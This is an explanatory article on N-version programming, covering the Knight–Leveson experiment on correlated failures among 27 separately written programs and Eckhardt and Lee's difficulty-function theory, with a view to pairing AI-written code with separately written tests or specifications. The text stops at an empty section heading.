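# Correlated failures in N-version programming and independently generated specifications

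## What N-version programming and separately written specifications are meant to achieve

N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable in which N teams write the same program from one requirements document, without talking to each other. The resulting programs, called versions, all run on the same input, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the one that the majority produced. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced the method in 1977. They conjectured that programmers working separately would rarely make the same mistake, so a mistake in one version would show up as a disagreement with the others.

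Programmers who use AI models now rely on a similar conjecture. One model writes a program, and a second model, or a new session of the first, writes the tests or formal specification that a computer checks it against. The benefit of using a second model or session depends on how often both make mistakes in the same place.

### From triplicated hardware to triplicated programs

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) credits the idea to Charles Babbage, who recommended having two computers, who were then people, do the same calculation. By the early 1960s engineers had worked out an electronic form. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analysed a machine in which three identical modules do each job and a voting circuit passes on the majority output, an idea taken from John von Neumann. If one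 module burns out, the other two outvote it. In theory, an ordinary computer has a probability of about 0.37 of running without failure for as long as its mean time to failure. Dividing it into 60 modules and triplicating each one would raise that probability to 0.95, if the voting circuits never failed.

That calculation assumes that the modules fail independently. This is a reasonable starting assumption for parts that wear out, although Littlewood and colleagues caution that complete independence is rare even in hardware. It cannot hold for identical copies of a program, because software fails from mistakes made in writing it rather than from wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes.

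Running identical copies of a program on two machines can still protect against some mistakes. These mistakes do harm only when a machine is in a particular state, and two machines are rarely in exactly the same state. In operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the software, this difference was enough to tolerate 82% of the failures that software caused. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats separate designs as necessary for tolerating mistakes that recur whenever the same input does.

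So Chen and Avižienis replaced the copies with versions written by separate teams. A shared specification fixes what the program must do, the format of its data, the points at which the computer compares results and the rule for settling differences. The teams decide everything else. Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, adds rules that isolate the teams and requirements meant to make their programs differ. Giving teams different programming languages or methods for this purpose is called forced diversity.

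### Faults, failures and two meanings of independence

A fault is a mistake in the text of a program, and a failure is a wrong output on a particular input. Suppose a shop's website charges £4 for delivery and nothing on orders of £50 or more, and the owner means £50 after any voucher. If the programmer compares £50 with the price before the voucher, the program has a fault. Most customers will never notice it. A failure occurs when a customer buys £55 of goods with a £10 voucher, because the program charges nothing for delivery when it should charge £4.

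Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification requires but the specification did not describe what people wanted. Correctness therefore has to be judged against the owner's intention, because the specification is only someone's attempt to write that intention down.

Complications of machine state aside, a program with a fault behaves the same way every time it receives the same input, so the element of chance is in which inputs arrive. Littlewood and colleagues therefore represent a program's unreliability as the set of all inputs on which it fails. Its probability of failure is the probability that the next input falls in that set. A coincident failure occurs when an input falls in the failure sets of two versions, so that both fail on it.

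The word "independent" is used for two different properties of a pair of versions, and much of the argument about N-version programming comes from confusing them. One is separate development, which means that the people who wrote the versions did not communicate. The other is statistical independence, which means that the probability of both versions failing equals the product of their separate probabilities of failure. Equivalently, learning that one version has failed on an input does not change the probability that the other fails on it. If two versions each fail on 1,000 of a million equally likely inputs, statistical independence means they share one failing input. They could also share none, which would be better than independence, or all 1,000.

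Isolation rules ensure that programs are developed separately, but experiments are needed to show whether the programs also fail independently. There was always some reason to doubt it, since two programmers who have never met may have learned from the same textbook and may both mishandle the same boundary case. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had this concern before they had data. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they reported that 27 separately written programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Theorists attribute such results to some inputs being harder than others for every programmer. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, distinguishes the assumption that separate teams will produce different faults from the much stronger assumption that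 their programs will fail independently.

The weaker assumption does not imply the stronger one, because different faults can make versions fail on the same input. If a second version of the shop's program crashes whenever a customer enters a voucher, its fault is different from the first version's, but both versions fail on the same £55 order. Knight and Leveson make this point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in response to researchers who found few identical faults and took that as support for the method. Counting identical faults can miss such failures, because a voter compares only the versions' outputs and has no access to the faults that caused them.

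### What statistical independence would buy

Suppose three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and their failures are statistically independent. The vote can go wrong only if at least two versions fail together. If p is the probability that one version fails, the chance that exactly two fail is 3p²(1 − p), since there are three possible pairs, and the chance that all three fail is p³. The sum is 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, this is 0.000002998, or about 3 inputs in a million. A single version would fail more than 300 times as often as the three-version system.

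Lyons and Vanderkulk derived this formula for hardware, though they wrote it in terms of survival rather than failure. They also noted that triplicating a module reduces reliability if a single module works less than half the time.

The result was attractive because showing the same reliability by testing alone would take far more inputs. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 realistic inputs in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than 1 input in 1,000. The number grows in proportion as the target gets stricter, so demonstrating 3 in a million directly would take about 1.5 million inputs. If the versions failed independently, testers could run a few thousand inputs through each one and calculate the combined system's failure rate from the individual rates. Some enthusiasts went further, and Knight and Leveson cite a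 suggestion that careful development procedures would become unnecessary and that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order.

However, multiplying failure rates gives far too low a figure if the versions' failures are even weakly correlated. Suppose each version still fails on 1 input in 1,000, but when one fails, each of the others has a 10% chance of failing on the same input. Any given pair of versions then fails together on 1 input in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million under independence. The three-version system loses its majority on between 1 and 3 inputs in 10,000, depending on how often all three fail at once. This is still three to ten times better than a single version, but it is 33 to 100 times worse than the independence calculation predicts, and a designer who relied on that calculation would have no way of knowing this.

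### A program and its check as a pair that compares

A system with only two versions cannot take a majority vote, so it can only detect a disagreement and stop. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the wing, and a lasting difference between their outputs disconnected the system, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Wherever stopping is safe, a pair is safer than a voting triple, since it lets a wrong output through only if both versions are wrong. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, a wrong output gets through on at most 1 input in a million under statistical independence, and on at most 1 in 10,000 if one version's failure carries a 10% chance of the other's. The drawback in either case is that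 the pair stops on about 2 inputs in 1,000.

Testers can also compare two versions before the program is put to use. They run both on many inputs, investigate every disagreement, and take agreement as a sign that both are right, so nobody has to work out the correct answers by hand. The second version serves as an oracle, the testers' term for whatever decides whether an output is correct. Patel and Hierons, in *A Mapping Study on Testing Non-testable Systems*, list this use of several versions among the techniques for programs that have no practical oracle of the ordinary kind.

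Most oracles are much smaller than a second program. The simplest is a test, which consists of one input and the output somebody expects. For the shop, a test might use a £55 order with a £10 voucher and an expected delivery charge of £4. A computer runs the program on that order and checks whether the charge is £4.

A type is a declared restriction on the kind of value a piece of code may take or return. If the programmer declares that the delivery charge is an amount of money, the compiler, which translates the program into a form a machine can run, will reject a program that returns the word "free". It will accept one that returns £0 when the answer should be £4, because both are amounts of money.

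A formal specification describes what a program must do, in a language precise enough for a machine to process. Here it could require that, for every order and voucher, the charge is zero when the price minus the voucher is at least £50, and £4 otherwise. Software tools can sometimes prove that a program meets the specification for every input, whereas a test checks only one.

Each of these checks is a second account of what the program should do, based on its writer's understanding of the same requirement. A program with a separately written check is therefore a two-version system of the kind that compares versions. As on the Swedish railway, a difference raises an alarm and agreement lets the program through, even if the second version is only partial (a few expected outputs, or a restriction on values). These are the possible outcomes for the £55 order with the £10 voucher, where the correct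 charge is £4.

| Program and check | Program's output | Output the check requires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | £4 | £4 | Passes, as it should |
| Program wrong, check right | £0 | £4 | Caught |
| Both wrong, differently | £0 | £5 | Usually caught |
| Both wrong, alike | £0 | £0 | Passes |
| Program right, check wrong | £4 | £0 | False alarm |
| Program wrong, no check covers this input | £0 | None | Passes |

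When the program and the check are both wrong but differ, comparing them usually exposes the problem, although whoever investigates has two faults to find. A check that accepts a range of outputs may miss the problem, because a wrong range can still include the wrong output. This case can arise only when more than one wrong output is possible. If the output is just yes or no, such as whether a customer gets free delivery, a program and a check that are both wrong about an order must agree.

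This row was also disputed in the debate over N-version programming. One critic of Knight and Leveson argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only when versions fail with similar outputs, so a majority failing in different ways should not count as a system failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has failed if it produces no output when somebody needs one. They are surely right about software that is flying an aircraft. The critic's way of counting fits better when the check runs on a programmer's desk, because the programmer runs it to find disagreements.

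A false alarm is often harmless. It becomes dangerous when the person or AI model investigating it trusts the check and edits the correct program until the alarm stops. The program and the check then share the same error, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare an oracle with a hypothetical one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Unsound oracles let failures through, and incomplete ones raise false alarms. Their definition also allows an oracle to give no verdict on some inputs, as in the last row of the table. In everyday use, a missing verdict counts as a pass, because a test suite reports success when none of its tests has failed.

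### Shared misreading and omission

In two rows of the table, a faulty program passes its check, and the pass alone does not show which of the two cases occurred. In a shared misreading, the program and the check are based on the same misunderstanding of the requirement, whereas in an omission, the check does not cover the faulty behaviour, so the fault passes even though no mistake was repeated.

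The reasoning behind N-version programming applies directly to shared misreading. If the programmer and the tester misunderstand different things, either misunderstanding produces a disagreement. The reasoning applies much less to omission, which can hide a fault without two people making the same mistake. A tester who understands the delivery rule perfectly, but writes two tests that don't involve vouchers, will pass the faulty program every time. Full versions are not open to this problem in the same way, because a version has to produce some output for every input, while a check does not. The three-version arithmetic therefore overstates the reliability of a program-and-check pair, even where the mistakes are independent.

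The remedies differ too. More tests from the same author will close omissions, but if that author believes the £50 applies before vouchers, every further test that touches the point will be based on the same belief. A common way of grading checks, which is to insert deliberate mistakes called seeded faults and count how many the check detects, has the same bias. Changing the delivery charge from £4 to £40 will show whether any test covers the charge, but not whether the tests' author understood the voucher rule, so tests based on the misreading can score very well.

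Formal specifications can have both problems. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties that someone wrote down. Avižienis and colleagues mention a well-known security policy that looked satisfactory until people noticed that its list omitted one kind of insecure behaviour. Misreading often starts in the requirements document that every author shares. If the shop's document mentions £50 but not vouchers, each author has to guess, and they are likely to make the same guess because it is the most natural one. Bishop identifies such gaps and ambiguities as the major cause of the faults that separately written versions shared in the early experiments.

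One response is to have separate specifications written as well. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which two authors each wrote a formal specification and the researchers compared the two mathematically before any programming began, so that a misreading could show up as a conflict between the documents. The two specifications still shared an earlier source, because both authors had to start from some common account of what the system was for.

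An AI model that writes a program and its tests in one session is a single author. A developer can now easily add a second author by opening a fresh context, meaning a new session without access to the first session's code, reasoning or tests, or by using a model from another company. Both options make separate development easier to arrange than it ever was with teams of people. But two sessions of one model are much more like the identical modules of 1962 than two programmers are, and companies train different models on much of the same public text. Does a second AI author misread requirements in different places from the first often enough to provide the independence this scheme needs?

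## The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine ran the first experiment designed mainly to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Earlier experiments with N-version programming could not settle the question. In two of them, the researchers accepted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed on it, so they would have missed any mistake that both programmers made. In others, researchers noticed shared mistakes but had not designed the experiments to allow a statistical test. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on the same million inputs.

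### The launch interceptor problem

The program belongs to an imaginary anti-missile system. It receives up to 100 two-dimensional points representing radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

It first checks whether each of 15 geometric conditions holds. The first condition is true if two consecutive points are farther apart than a given length, and the second if three consecutive points do not fit inside a circle of a given radius. Others concern the angle that three points form, the area of a triangle, or the distance of points from a line. Several apply an earlier condition to points separated by a given number of other points. The lengths, radii and gaps are inputs, so they change from one run to the next.

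The program then combines the conditions in pairs, using a 15-by-15 input table that specifies "and", "or" or no combination for each pair. It writes the results into a second 15-by-15 array and reduces that array to a list of 15 values, one per condition. A value is true if its condition does not matter for this launch, or if everything in its row of the array is true. The program decides to launch only if all 15 values are true. The array, the list and the decision together make 241 true-or-false outputs. Only the launch decision has any effect outside the program, but Knight and Leveson checked all 241 outputs.

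The problem came from an aerospace company, and the Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a smaller study with three versions. That study exposed ambiguities in the requirements document, which Knight and Leveson rewrote before giving it to the programmers. The study also produced false disagreements, because programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order can get slightly different answers. So Knight and Leveson gave every programmer a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits, and told them to use it for all such comparisons.

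### How the students wrote and tested their programs

The programmers were students in graduate and final-year undergraduate classes, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. Each wrote a complete program alone in Pascal. Knight and Leveson explained the purpose of the experiment and told the students not to discuss the work with each other, but did not impose a development method or restrict their reading. Students emailed questions about the requirements. If a question exposed a general flaw in the requirements document, everyone received the answer. According to their logs, the students spent an average of about 5 hours reading the requirements, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging it.

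The students had 15 example inputs with correct outputs to debug against. When a student thought the program was finished, it had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program. A common test would have removed any fault it detected from all the programs, hiding some of the overlap they were looking for.

They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs, using 15 computers between May and September 1984. They compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which they called the gold program. The Research Triangle Institute had already run the gold program's original Fortran version on several million inputs, and a group at Virginia reviewed the Pascal translation line by line. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the gold program's.

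A mistake in the gold program would have made every correct version appear to fail on the same input. But no more than eight versions failed on any one input, and Knight and Leveson later traced the failures to faults in the students' programs. They would have missed a mistake common to all 28 programs, although finding it could only have increased the number of shared failures.

### Failures on a million inputs

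The programs were very reliable, and most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated. Six of the 27 never failed. Twenty-three, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. Twenty-one versions therefore failed at least once, although *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated the experiment with AI agents, gives the number as 24.

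Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight versions failed together on two of them. The table compares these counts with those expected if the versions had failed independently at their observed rates.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 983,539 | 981,165 |
| 1 | 15,206 | 18,708 |
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
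| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 361 | Less than 0.01 |

The versions tended to fail on the same inputs. More inputs than expected under independence caused no failures, and fewer caused exactly one version to fail. The gap was widest for inputs on which three or more versions failed. If failures had been independent, most runs of a million inputs would have included no such input, but Knight and Leveson found 704.

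In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so students sharing a university and teachers cannot alone explain the overlap. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in total, so under independence the two would probably have shared no failures. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14, from Irvine, both failed on all 71. Over all pairs of versions from different universities, joint failures were about 30 times as common as independence implies. For pairs from the same university the figure was about 40 times, so separating the programmers by 3,000 miles made only a modest difference.

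The overlap also varied between pairs of versions. Versions 21 and 24, which failed 92 and 260 times, shared no failures with any Virginia program. Version 22, which failed most often, failed together with version 6 on 15 inputs, compared with about 11 expected if their failures were independent. Some pairs came close to the behaviour that Chen and Avižienis had hoped for, but nobody could have identified them before the tests.

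### The statistical test

Separate programs will sometimes fail together by chance, so Knight and Leveson had to calculate how often. Let p₁, p₂, …, p₂₇ be the versions' probabilities of failure. If the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

To get the probability that only version 1 fails, replace the factor (1 − p₁) in this product with p₁. Doing the same for each version in turn and adding the results gives the probability that exactly one fails:

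P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇).

The remaining possibility is that more than one fails, with probability

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

With the observed failure rates, P₀ is about 0.98117, P₁ about 0.01871 and P_more about 0.000127. A million inputs should therefore produce about 127 coincident failures, which is also the figure in the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026). The experiment produced 1,255, about ten times as many.

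Chance alone would make the count vary from one million inputs to the next. If K is the number of coincident failures among n inputs, independence gives K a binomial distribution, the same kind that describes the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is nP_more and its standard deviation is the square root of nP_more(1 − P_more), here about 11. The test statistic measures how many standard deviations separate the observed count from the mean:

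z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more)).

Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51, though their published failure counts give a value nearer 100.2. Any value above 2.33 would have let them reject independence at the 99% confidence level. The formula approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one. The Shape of Code points out that this approximation is unreliable for probabilities close to zero, but here z is so far above 2.33 that the conclusion is the same.

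The test assumes that each version is equally likely to fail on every input. Knight and Leveson justify this by saying that they generated the inputs at random and knew of no faults beforehand. But a faulty program always fails on some inputs and never on others, and some inputs may be harder for every programmer, which would make programs fail together even if their authors worked in isolation. So z is strong evidence that the failures were dependent, but it does not identify the cause.

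The failure rate of three-version systems is a better measure than z of how much the dependence matters to a designer, because with a million inputs even a mild correlation produces a large z. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* puts the average rate for three-version systems built from these programs at 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for a single version. More exactly, the published counts imply that a triple chosen at random loses its majority on about 37 inputs in a million, while the average single version fails on 702, so voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently, the average triple would have failed on only about 1 input in a million. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about 34.

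When two versions only compare outputs, both fail on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with 0.4 if their failures were independent. Some of those 13 joint failures would still have raised an alarm, because two failing versions can differ in which of the 241 outputs they set to true.

### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 21 programs that failed. The number of faults in a program poorly predicted how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times.

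About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The rest were often ordinary slips. In one program, one path through a function never set the function's result, so the function returned whatever was already in that memory location. That value was sometimes acceptable, and the program failed only 607 times. Another programmer passed three points to a function but gave the second point the first one's y-coordinate. The program used such coordinates constantly, but the mistake caused only 1,297 failures. Several versions contained similar slips, which Knight and Leveson still class among the unique faults.

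The common faults were more obscure. Some of the 15 conditions require the program to compare angles, and four programmers compared their cosines instead. This works in exact arithmetic, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. For example, an angle of 3.14109 radians is smaller than 180 degrees, which is 3.14159 radians to six digits. Their cosines are −0.99999987 and −1, which are the same when rounded to six digits, so a program that compares cosines can treat the angles as equal. Knight and Leveson attribute this fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, the study of how calculations behave on machines with limited precision.

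The other common fault concerns three points on a straight line. A program can detect this by treating one of the points as the corner of an angle, which is zero if the other two points lie in the same direction from it and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot to check for 180 degrees.

Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs that contained it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The missing 180-degree case made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Knight and Leveson attributed the difference in numbers to how the fault interacted with the rest of each program.

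In their opinion none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the requirements document. That matters for anyone who hopes that clearer requirements will be enough, because the students apparently understood what the program had to do and still made the same mathematical mistakes. A second author helps with such mistakes only if he or she knows something that the first does not. (Ron and colleagues, who gave the same document to AI agents, blame it for more of the trouble.)

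Knight and Leveson offered two further explanations for the high proportion of common faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, which fits the students' surprisingly similar questionnaire answers about what had caused them the most difficulty. Alternatively, compilers and tests may be better at catching random slips than shared misconceptions, so that the faults left in a finished program are disproportionately the common ones. If so, testing each version thoroughly makes it more reliable but leaves the surviving faults more alike.

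### Different mistakes, same inputs

Susan Brilliant wrote her master's thesis on the faults in the 27 programs, and the full analysis appeared five years later in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990). The three researchers confirmed that programmers had in some cases made equivalent logical errors. They also found that apparently different errors had caused correlated failures. These faults could be in unrelated parts of the programs, which Knight and Leveson say puzzled them at first.

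Their explanation is that some special-case inputs cause trouble at several places in a solution. Three points on a line would be an example. Suppose one programmer finds the circle through three points with a formula that divides by the area of the triangle they form. When the points lie on a line, the area is zero and the program crashes. Another programmer avoids that formula by checking for lines first, but forgets the 180-degree case. The two mistakes are unrelated, but both programs can fail on the same three points.

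Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, define an error's input domain as the set of inputs on which it causes a failure. Two errors are conceptually related if they come from the same or similar misconceptions, and they cause coincident failures if their input domains overlap significantly. Errors can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. The four programs that compared cosines had related errors whose input domains barely overlapped, and Brilliant and her co-authors found unrelated errors whose domains overlapped significantly.

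Some of these domains are extremely small. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes how Knight and Paul Ammann mapped the regions in which particular faults made the students' programs fail. They varied two coordinates of the radar points and held everything else fixed. In each region they mapped, the program failed at every point they tried inside the boundary. They mapped one region in steps of 0.2, on coordinates that ran from −40 to 40, but another required steps of 0.000001, and a tester would be very unlikely to hit it by chance. They also moved every radar point by a small distance, such as 0.01, and ran the same program again. For some faults this nearly always produced a correct output, while for others the program usually failed again.

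Brilliant and her co-authors concluded from these findings that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. Supporters of N-version programming argued the opposite.

### The criticisms and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They had their own results from the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA), including some from six versions of a flight-control program written in six languages. Knight and Leveson at first answered only in private, but in 1990 they published a reply that quotes the criticisms one by one.

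Avižienis objected that Knight and Leveson had used "classroom programmers" working alone on a course project. Those in the UCLA flight-control experiment had worked in pairs, on a salary, during a summer without classes. Knight and Leveson replied that all the experiments had used students, and that they could not see why pay or a summer timetable would make two people's mistakes less alike. They conceded that professionals might produce different results, but suggested that students' errors might well be more random. One of their programmers had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, and this person's faults caused failures that correlated with those of a student who had no professional experience. This is only one case, and most of the 27 programmers had worked in computing for less than a year, so the experiment cannot show how professionals would have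 done. The Shape of Code suggests that the use of students explains the high error rate in 1986, because later studies with human programmers found lower ones, but a lower error rate would not show whether the remaining failures coincide.

The critics also called the programs too small. The requirements document was 6 pages long and a student could meet it in 327 lines, whereas the UCLA flight-control experiment had a 64-page specification and needed at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that the programs in both experiments were tiny by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program starts at about 50,000 lines. They had already accepted in 1986 that their result applied only to small components. Many faults in large systems occur where components connect, and the experiment did not test for those. However, they expected most projects could afford to duplicate only their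 most critical functions, which might well be small.

A related objection, that such a short problem left little room for the programs to differ, has a stronger reply. The UCLA specification was long because it contained much of the design, including exact algorithms for some operations and intermediate values that every version had to produce for comparison. The UCLA researchers had themselves written that such details limited the diversity of the programs. Knight and Leveson had removed all information about algorithms from their specification, and they judged that the resulting programs differed widely in structure, methods and data. They admitted that they could not check this because diversity had no precise definition.

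The longest dispute was about the development process. Avižienis wrote that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph called 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance test, which was only meant to ensure that each version was fit for the experiment. They agreed that their procedures would not have been enough for life-critical software, and had never claimed otherwise. But their programs failed 0.07% of the time on average, whereas those in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27% of inputs. Knight and Leveson allowed that UCLA may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

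Knight and Leveson also doubted that more testing would have removed the common faults. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because the people preparing the tests are likely to make the same mistakes as programmers. If they are right, separately written tests can suffer from the same dependence as separately written programs.

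Avižienis also complained that the experiment lacked documented rules for keeping programmers apart. Knight and Leveson replied that they had published their rules, which were the same as UCLA's, and that many of their programmers lived on opposite sides of the country and did not know each other. The joint failures between Virginia and Irvine programs are good evidence on this point, because conversation between classmates could not have caused them.

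Knight and Leveson compared all 241 outputs. Lyu and Avižienis misread them when they claimed that they had looked only at the launch decision. A more reasonable worry is that versions could be wrong about different outputs on the same input, so a separate vote on each output might still give 241 correct answers. Knight and Leveson reported that a later analysis repeated the voting output by output and got identical results.

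Finally, the critics argued that their own experiments had produced different results, because the flight-control versions contained very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had tested those versions for statistical independence or published the failure rates needed to do so. They added that a group at NASA's Langley Research Center, which included Kelly, had meanwhile collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs and had also rejected independence. The NASA result is a better answer than any argument about method, because the NASA programmers had followed a process close to the one the critics recommended. The critics never produced a controlled comparison in which their process reduced the number of coincident failures.

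### The authors' own conclusion

Some of the anger came from readers who took the experiment as a verdict on N-version programming as a whole. Knight and Leveson had written that their result "does not mean that N-version programming does not work". They concluded that, for this problem, the assumption of independent failures did not hold, so a system might be less reliable than calculations based on that assumption would suggest. They did not know whether the result extended to other programs and asked for more experiments.

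Knight and Leveson's one piece of practical advice in 1986 was to defer using N-version programming in systems where failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available. As they quoted it in 1990, this advice applied to systems whose reliability analysis had assumed independence. By then they also said that N-version programming would not be their first choice for making software safer. They added that Shimeall and Leveson's was the only university experiment that had tried to compare it with alternatives on which the money might be better spent, such as more thorough testing or formal verification. American regulators expected critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and Knight and Leveson knew of no demonstration that separately written versions could guarantee anything close to that.

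Knight and Leveson did not rule out that more than three versions might reach a required reliability. To calculate how many, a designer would need a formula that accounts for coincident errors. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published one in a NASA report in January 1985.

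## The probability theory of failing together

Eckhardt and Lee's formula accounts for coincident failures without assuming that the programmers influenced each other. The only assumption it adds to the hardware calculation is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer.

### Difficulty varies from input to input

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine everyone who might write a program to a given specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion of these people whose programs would fail on input x. Later researchers named θ the difficulty function. For the shop's delivery charge, θ might be almost zero for an order without a voucher, and 0.3 for the £55 order with the £10 voucher.

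Commissioning a version then amounts to drawing one program at random from this population, and commissioning two from isolated teams amounts to making two independent draws. This is about the strongest form of separate development possible.

Consider a single input x. The first version fails on it with probability θ(x), and so does the second, so both fail with probability θ(x)². For this input the versions are statistically independent. But a user sends many different inputs, so write E for the average over inputs, with each one weighted by how often it arrives. One version fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])² by definition. Therefore

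P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (E[θ])², which omits the variance of θ. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic case, therefore, even versions from wholly independent authors will on average fail together more often than statistical independence implies.

The reason is that a failure carries information about the input. If one version fails on an unknown input, that input is probably a hard one, and the other version is in more danger than usual. Dividing the formula by E[θ] gives the size of the effect:

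P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

Once the input is known, the first version's failure gives no further information about whether the second will fail. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

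A low failure rate does not show that programs fail independently. Very reliable programs can have strongly correlated failures if their few failures occur on the same few inputs.

### One failure rate, many possible results

Suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0 on 99% of inputs and 0.1 on the other 1%. A single version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is a hundred times the 0.000001 expected if their failures were independent.

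In a two-out-of-three vote, at least two versions fail on a hard input with probability 3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 0.028. Since only 1% of inputs are hard, the system fails with probability 0.00028. This is about 93 times the rate if the versions failed independently, but still less than a third of a single version's failure rate.

Other difficulty functions give the same failure rate for a single version but very different results for a pair or a triple. In every row of this table, a single version fails on 1,000 inputs in a million.

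| Where the difficulty lies | Two versions fail together, per million inputs | Vote of three fails, per million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.001 on every input | 1 | 3 |
| θ = 0.01 on 10% of inputs | 10 | 30 |
| θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs | 100 | 280 |
| θ = 0.6 on 1 input in 600 | 600 | 1,080 |
| θ = 1 on 0.1% of inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the top row, failures are statistically independent. In the bottom row, the versions are identical copies or come from a population whose members all make the same mistakes, so a second version does not reduce the chance of failure.

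With θ = 0.6, voting is less reliable than using one version, because most versions fail on the hard inputs and outvote any that are correct. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting among an odd number of versions improves average reliability if no input causes more than half the population of versions to fail. If some inputs do, adding versions improves reliability on the easier inputs and reduces it on the hardest. In one of their examples, reliability peaked at seven versions and then declined.

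In another example, a single version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and 10% of programmers got the hardest inputs wrong. Five versions would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion if they had failed independently, but because the difficulty was uneven, it took 17. Eckhardt and Lee invented these difficulty functions because nobody had measured a real one.

### Inputs can be hard without confusing anyone

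The formula works the same way whatever makes θ uneven. The word "difficulty" suggests that people find certain inputs confusing, as they might with vouchers or three points on a line, but Bishop describes a cause unrelated to confusion.

Many programs combine several conditions with "or", so the output is true if any condition is true. A mistake in one condition then affects the output only when all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false on 1% of inputs, and each version independently miscalculates its condition on a random 10% of inputs. The mistakes are independent, but they can affect the output only on that 1%. For output failures, θ is therefore 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere, and two versions fail together a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

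Bishop calls this error masking, and notes that the launch interceptor problem contains many such "or" operations. By his analysis, masking could have raised the rate of joint failures in that problem by a factor of ten to a hundred. Masking cannot be the whole explanation, since Knight and Leveson traced some of the failures to mistakes that several programmers had made. But because of masking, a high rate of joint failure is not by itself evidence that the programmers think alike.

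### Giving the authors different methods

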